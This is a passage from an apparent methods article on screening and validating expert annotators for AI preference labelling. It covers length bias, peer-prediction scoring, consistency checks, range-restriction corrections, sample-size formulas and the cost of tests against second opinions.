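That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the others, the advantage shrank, which they call an out-of-sample penalty. The weighted combinations had about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the simple averages when four-fifths of the questions were used to set the weights. But they were about twice as informative, and on the two scores combined they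 still did better in 26 of the 33 projects. If the weights made no difference, the probability of a result that good would be about 0.001.

Critics have questioned how well Cooke's method works on questions that were not used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke's review, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one question at a time from 14 projects and tried to predict it from the rest. The weighted combination did better in nine, which could have been luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 projects, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

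Cooke, who helped devise the method, argues that testing it by removing one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast gives each result a 50% chance. If the researcher removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the researcher then tests that forecast on the tail they removed. Removing one of the heads lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the method looks worse whichever result is removed.

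The bias is real and is a good reason to test on larger groups of questions. But the example also shows how much changing a single answer can shift the weights, and Colson and Cooke found that weights based on few questions were volatile. In one San Diego project, the weighted combination beat the simple average on the questions used to set the weights but did worse on new ones, no matter how many questions the researchers had used for the weighting. An annotation company that ranks its experts by a dozen hidden items will probably have some of the same problems.

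Estimating ranges is quite different from choosing the better of two answers, because much of the skill is knowing how uncertain to be. This evidence also has the same limit as the evidence on annotators. Colson and Cooke used performance on questions with known answers to predict performance on other questions with known answers, since researchers can rarely observe the quantities the experts were hired to estimate.

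### What developers can learn from a checkable score

The strongest case for checkable items is as a predictor of how well an annotator will spot errors. Finding a missing case in a test item takes much the same skill as finding one in an answer that no test suite covers. But the results on security and on faults behind correct answers suggest that spotting errors takes several skills, so the errors on the test should resemble those in the paid work. For example, an annotator who will compare database code should see some items with security flaws, and a scanner can help produce the answer key.

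Checkable items provide little information about how annotators weigh clarity and usefulness. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) compared crowd workers' answers to two sets of questions. On the more subjective set, the workers fell into three groups whose members tended to answer alike, but no such groups appeared on the more objective set. The paper therefore treats each worker as having their own correct answer to a subjective question, and measures how reliably they give it. On this view, two careful, consistent annotators could still disagree about which explanation is clearer, and a checkable item can't show which group a candidate would belong to.

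A carefully built test may also hide the influence of length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs from different quality levels and preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated some of the weaker outputs to reverse which of the two was longer, and returning annotators judged 300 such pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance, or 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. The annotators were not necessarily biased, because a better answer may need to be longer.

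The two answers in each test item should be about the same length so that candidates can't use length to guess, but then the developer can't tell which candidates favor longer answers. To find out, the developer could add a few pairs in which the wrong answer is much longer and an equal number in which it is much shorter, then compare each candidate's accuracy on the two kinds. A candidate who does far worse when the wrong answer is longer probably favors longer answers in open-ended comparisons too, although these items can't show what length the candidate would consider right when both answers are correct.

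Effort is easier to predict, but only from hidden items, since nearly everyone tries hard on an entry test. Someone who skims checkable pairs probably skims open-ended ones too, provided they can't tell the two apart. Effort also seems fairly stable, at least in simple work. The crowd workers Hata and colleagues followed stayed about as accurate as they were at the start.

Annotators may be more tempted to skim in open-ended work, though. The CodePrefBench programmers took about 9 minutes to compare two programs for efficiency or security, but 6.8 minutes for correctness. An annotator may be willing to spend 6.8 minutes on every pair but not 9.

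### Whether such tests favour people who overvalue correctness

A developer who hires people for spotting errors might end up with annotators who care about little else. Whether this happens depends partly on how the developer builds the test items. Suppose an annotator gives correctness a weight of *w* and clarity a weight of 1 − *w*, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the two answers in an item are equally clear, anyone who sees the error and gives correctness any weight will pick the right one. The test then doesn't distinguish people who balance the two qualities from people who ignore clarity.

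It is different if the wrong answer is clearer. Suppose the right answer leads by one point on correctness and trails by two on clarity. An annotator will prefer it only if:

*w* − 2(1 − *w*) > 0, or *w* > 2/3

A test full of such pairs would select people who care at least twice as much about correctness as about clarity. The pairs are still useful, because models often make mistakes in fluent prose. The developer can avoid most of the problem by asking candidates which answer is correct instead of which is better, so that they can set their own tastes aside.

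Hidden items may have a similar effect after hiring. If an annotator's pay depends only on items where the more correct answer is always the right choice, the safest policy is to prefer the more correct answer everywhere, whatever the instructions say about clarity. In the study by Inglis and colleagues, applied mathematicians were more willing than pure mathematicians to accept the calculus proof. A screening test that favors applicants from one background could therefore also select for that background's standards. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in annotators.

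In much expert work, the developer wants annotators to strongly prefer correct answers, since a proof with a gap fails however well it is written. This preference does harm when annotators apply it to trivial mistakes. Suppose that in one in ten open-ended pairs, the better answer contains a trivial mistake, such as a mislabelled variable in an explanation, and the worse answer contains none. An annotator who rejects any answer with a mistake will get all of these pairs wrong and can't score above 90% on the open-ended pairs, even if they would get every checkable item right.

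On those pairs, being good at spotting errors makes such an annotator's labels worse, because someone less observant would miss the slip and choose the better answer. Hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't help, since they would all make the same choice and the reward model would learn from it. The developer can reduce the problem by explaining in the instructions how much a harmless slip should count, and by giving new annotators a few practice pairs in which the better answer contains such a slip.

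## Measuring the link within one's own project

Without published evidence on how well experts' test scores predict how well they make open-ended comparisons, a developer has to measure this relationship itself, using a method from the psychology of hiring. The developer tests a group of applicants, lets some of them do the job regardless of their scores, and checks whether the high scorers do it better. Deciding what "better" means and finding enough people are the hard parts.

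### A validation study step by step

Suppose 200 people apply, and 46 of them (23%) pass the entry test. The developer can proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone takes the test, write down how to score it and which criterion to use.
2. Draw 85 of the 200 applicants at random for a paid trial, including people who failed.
3. Give all 85 the same 30 open-ended pairs, with the instructions and tools they would have on the job.
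4. Have people who don't know the test results judge the quality of the work.
5. Calculate the correlation between the test scores and the quality of the work.

Fixing the plan in advance stops the developer from trying different analyses until one appears to show a link. If the test predicts nothing and the developer tries ten independent combinations of scoring rule and criterion, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

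The trial would include about 20 people who passed and 65 who failed, and the other 26 or so who passed could start work immediately. The developer can leave the trial labels out of the training data. Paying people who failed is the only way to find out whether the test rejects good annotators. The US Army Air Forces paid much more for this information when psychologists in its Aviation Psychology Program (1941–1946) had about 1,000 applicants enter pilot training regardless of their test scores.

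A cheaper design admits everyone who passed and a random quarter of those who failed, then gives each admitted person who failed a weight of four in the calculation. The result is less precise than one from the same number of people drawn at random. In either design, participants shouldn't learn their test results until the trial is over, because people who know they failed may not try as hard.

### Agreement with senior experts

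The best criterion is probably agreement with a panel of senior experts. All the participants label the same pairs, so the panel needs to judge each pair only once. If the experts judge the pairs before the trial and never see the participants' labels, they can't be influenced by anyone's test score.

One expert is not enough. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that individual people's ratings of AI-written interpretations had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability:

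*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, three experts reach 0.75 and five reach 0.83.

The experts will still split on some pairs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which a project should fix, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience, which it should record. The developer can therefore ask the experts for their reasons after they vote. An expert who overlooked an error can change their vote. If the experts weigh clarity and detail differently, the developer can keep the split and give each participant credit equal to the share of the panel that chose the same answer. On a pair that split the panel 3 to 2, a participant who sides with the minority then gets 0.4 instead of 0.6.

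A panel may also have tastes that the model's users don't share. If the panelists also wrote the test, their blind spots will affect both the test and the criterion, which makes the test look more predictive than it is. The panel should therefore exclude anyone who wrote the test.

### Agreement with other annotators

Comparing participants with each other avoids paying for a panel, but it penalises anyone with unusual tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

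The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other, vague prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%. The prompts in both datasets were general requests, so errors probably matter more when experts compare proofs or programs. Even so, an annotator who often disagrees with colleagues may be making no mistakes.

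Agreement also depends on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science judge the answers in 720 pairs, both one at a time and side by side. When comparing side by side, two students gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs. But the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those that did so in the other. A developer who uses agreement as the criterion should therefore measure it in the format of the paid work.

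Agreement is a better guide to accuracy when most people are right. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI judge is as good as human annotators by measuring how well panels agree when the AI is on them. On 300 items with known answers, where people were right 94% of the time, the method passed eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person and rejected all 36 that were less accurate. But the paper advises against using the method when agreement between people is below 0.2, because uninformative judges start to pass not far below that level. The kappas in the chatbot datasets were not much above 0.2, although the two measures may not be directly comparable.

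### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods score people against each other without gold labels. Rewarding agreement alone would favour people who always give the most common response. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a method that rewards two people for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the agreement expected between their responses to different items.

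Suppose two careful annotators both prefer the first answer on 40% of pairs, both prefer the second on 30%, and disagree on the rest, so they agree on 70% of pairs. Each chooses the first answer 55% of the time, so their choices on two different pairs would match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Each scores the difference, 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. Someone who always chooses the first answer would match a careful colleague on 55% of shared pairs and 55% of different pairs, for a score of zero.

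Shnayder and colleagues prove that under a more general version of this rule, no strategy pays more than honest work, and responding without looking at the items pays less. But the proof assumes that people can learn only one thing about each item. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that people can also see at a glance how long an answer is or how it is formatted. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, and it comes first half the time, their choices match on every shared pair and half the time when compared across different pairs. They score 0.5, more than twice as much as the careful annotators.

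Gao and colleagues prove that no general scheme based only on people's reports can guarantee that honest work pays best in such cases. They recommend comparing a random share of the reports with a trusted evaluator's and paying a fixed amount for the rest. This requires fewer trusted reports than combining the comparison with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined.

Annotators who copy AI verdicts will agree with each other even if they don't mean to coordinate. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this by comparing annotators only within groups of items that received the same AI label. If the AI preferred the first answer in every pair in a group, two annotators who copied it would agree just as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so they would score zero.

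This works only if the developer's AI labels resemble the ones that annotators are copying. In the researchers' tests, the labels were similar enough to catch people who copied or guessed on some of the items, but not to catch someone who works out an answer and then adjusts it to fit the AI's. Catching that person might take many verified labels.

Even without cheating, peer-prediction scores can be a poor measure of quality. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested the methods on simulated students and on real peer-grading data. Most of the methods were worse than simple baselines at measuring how well each student graded, and those that did best were also the easiest to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how students grade helped in some cases. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) adds that when everybody makes little effort, each person's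 score depends on colleagues' careless answers and is mostly noise. For a validation study, a panel is a safer choice.

### Consistency on repeated pairs

The developer can also show participants some pairs twice and check whether they choose the same answer both times. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

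Other tasks produce steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.47 between their overall ratings. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to check that annotators were paying attention. A developer can do the same with preference comparisons, where the right response to an identical pair is a tie.

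An annotator can be consistent without being right, for example by always choosing the longer answer, or by always taking "helpful" to mean "detailed" when the developer meant something else. Selecting for consistency can also change which opinions the labels express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more consistent half of the annotators in one dataset rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers don't know whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

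Repeated pairs still help estimate how much of the variation in people's labels is due to chance. They may be the only way to find inconsistent annotators, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

### Reasons, later errors and reward models

A developer could instead judge participants by the reasons they give. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), an AI judge scored how specific each written explanation was, and researchers reviewed annotators whose explanations were often flagged. They removed annotators who had done poor work and discarded all their labels. This can catch people who write "A is better" every time, but it also favours fluent writers, and Wu's swapped answers showed that people can justify choices they never made.

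Errors discovered later are harder to dispute. If a user finds that a program crashes, the annotator who preferred it over a working one was probably wrong. But people find errors only in answers they look at again, so annotators who work on obscure subjects will seem more accurate. These errors are also the kind that checkable items test for, so the correlation would overstate how well the test predicts judgments of clarity and usefulness.

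*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a way to assess chatbot users, whom a company can't easily test. The company shows them answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and records how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. However, that answer isn't always better. If it is better on 80% of prompts, a perfect judge would score 80%, while someone who merely recognised the stronger model's style could score 100%.

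The labels are meant for training a reward model, but 30 per person are far too few to train a separate model for each participant and use its performance as the criterion. The developer could pool the labels of high scorers and those of low scorers and train one model on each group, though this would give a comparison between two models instead of a correlation across 85 people. The developer should test both models on the panel's choices. If it tested each model on new labels from the same group, people who always chose the longer answer would appear to be excellent annotators, because their labels are easy to predict.

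Reward models can also hide uncertainty in the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined one that gave the higher-scoring answer an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a preference. When most annotators had rated the answers as tied, it still gave one answer a 76% chance.

### Why the measured correlation is too low

Chance affects both the test scores and the criterion, and this shrinks the correlation between them:

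measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the test's reliability is 0.6 and the criterion's reliability is 0.5, the developer will measure a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27.

A criterion reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a short trial. If participants' true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 30 pairs give a reliability of about 0.5, and 100 pairs give about 0.78. Mistakes by the panel would lower both figures.

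The correlation shrinks further if the developer studies only people who passed, because their test scores differ less. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, give an example of 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and performance had a correlation of 0.60. Among the half with the highest test scores, the correlation was 0.40. In another example, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.29 in the top 30% and 0.26 in the top 20%. If the developer studied only the 23% who passed the entry test, the measured correlation of 0.27 would fall to about 0.14.

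This can also make a good test look worse than its alternatives. Dunbar and Linn compare a selection test and another measure, whose correlations with performance are 0.50 and 0.45. Among the top 30% on the test, the correlations are 0.29 for the test and 0.33 for the other measure. A developer who studied only the people it had hired might conclude that years of experience predict performance better than the test does, when the opposite is true.

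A developer who has data only on people who passed can partly correct for this. If *r* is their correlation, and *u* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people who passed, the estimate for all applicants is:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

In the simulation, the formula raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.58, close to the true 0.60. The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores, that it varies equally around that line, and that the test alone decided who got in. When Dunbar and Linn selected people on a related measure instead, the formula gave 0.54. They say that the correlation should ideally come from a random sample of applicants.

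### How many people to include

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the 5% level, the developer needs about this many people:

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / artanh *r*)²

artanh(*r*) is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of *r*, which is close to *r* when *r* is small. The formula gives 85 people for a correlation of 0.3. It gives a little over 100 for 0.27 and about 400 for 0.14, so studying only those who passed would require roughly four times as many participants.

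At nine minutes per pair and $100 an hour, 85 people labelling 30 pairs each would cost about $38,000. The money is usually better spent on more people than on more pairs per person. In the example with a true correlation of 0.5, the developer could reach the same power with about 65 people labelling 100 pairs each, but that would take more than twice as much labelling.

Small studies give very imprecise estimates of the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 among 85 people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.48. With 20 people, the interval is −0.16 to 0.66, so the test could be excellent or slightly harmful. A small project can combine results from several rounds of hiring if it keeps the test and the criterion the same.

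### What the test is worth

The expected gain in accuracy from selecting on the test is:

gain = validity × selection intensity × standard deviation of accuracy

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the average score of the people admitted exceeds the average of all applicants. Admitting the top 23% gives an intensity of about 1.3. The table shows the gain in accuracy if accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the number of extra correct labels from an annotator who labels about 670 pairs in 100 hours.

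| Validity | Gain in accuracy | Extra correct labels in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 point | 7 |
| 0.3 | 3 points | 21 |
| 0.6 | 6 points | 42 |

The validity in this formula is the correlation between actual test scores and true accuracy. The developer should therefore divide the measured correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which turns 0.27 into 0.39. It should not also correct for the test's unreliability, because it has to select people by their actual scores.

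The developer could spend the same money on second opinions. If each test costs $100 and 23% of applicants pass, testing costs about $435 per person hired. At $15 per label, that would buy 29 more labels. Suppose a second annotator labels a pair and a third settles any disagreement. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the final label is right 84% of the time. The 29 extra labels would cover about 21 pairs and correct only two wrong labels on average.

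Over 100 hours of work, the test is therefore a much better use of $435 than second opinions, even at a validity of 0.1. At a validity of 0.3, it breaks even with them after about ten hours of work. For a shorter job, the developer would do better to skip the test and buy more labels.

A developer who needs very accurate labels needs second opinions as well as a test. Getting a second opinion on every pair, and a third where needed, costs 2.4 times as much as single labels but raises accuracy by 9 points. If the test has already raised average accuracy to 78%, the same procedure raises it to 88%.

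Second opinions help less when annotators make the same mistakes or when neither answer is clearly better. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined four judgments of each pair of answers, two from each format, and the most disputed pairs still had no clear winner. For such pairs, the developer mainly learns from a second opinion that the label is doubtful.

### Keeping, reweighting or dropping the test

With 85 randomly chosen applicants, a measured correlation above about 0.21 is statistically significant. The developer should then keep the test if the expected gain justifies its cost, including the cost of finding enough applicants to reject three-quarters of them.

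If the correlation is positive but smaller, the result is inconclusive. The test may still be worth using because it costs much less than the labels. The developer can lower the pass mark and, in each round of hiring, keep admitting a few people who fail until the result is clearer.

If the measured correlation is about zero, its confidence interval extends up to 0.21, or 0.30 after correcting for the criterion's reliability. The true gain is unlikely to exceed 3 points and may well be zero, so the developer should drop the test and spend the money on paid trials or second opinions. A clearly negative correlation is also a reason to drop the test, once the developer has checked the answer key for reversed items.

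Before doing either, the developer should plot test scores against accuracy, because a single correlation can hide a useful pattern. If accuracy rises steeply up to a score of 6 out of 12 and then levels off, the test identifies people who can't do the work but doesn't rank the rest. In that case, the developer should keep the test, set the pass mark at 6, and choose among those who pass by how well they do on a few trial comparisons.

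Reweighting makes sense when some parts of the test predict much better than others. For example, the judging items might correlate at 0.35 with the panel's verdicts and the solving items at only 0.05. The developer can then give the judging items most of the weight. It should choose the weights using half the participants and test them on the other half.

The developer can also give more weight to labels from people who scored well, as the classical model does with expert panels. Cooke's *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) reviews an analysis of 62 panels. Weighting beat simple averaging on new questions in 45 of them.

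In Cooke's calculations, a severely overconfident expert has a 24% chance of scoring higher on statistical accuracy than a well-calibrated one after five questions, and a 14% chance after ten. A developer who weights labels should therefore combine the entry test results with results from the hidden items that annotators have since completed.
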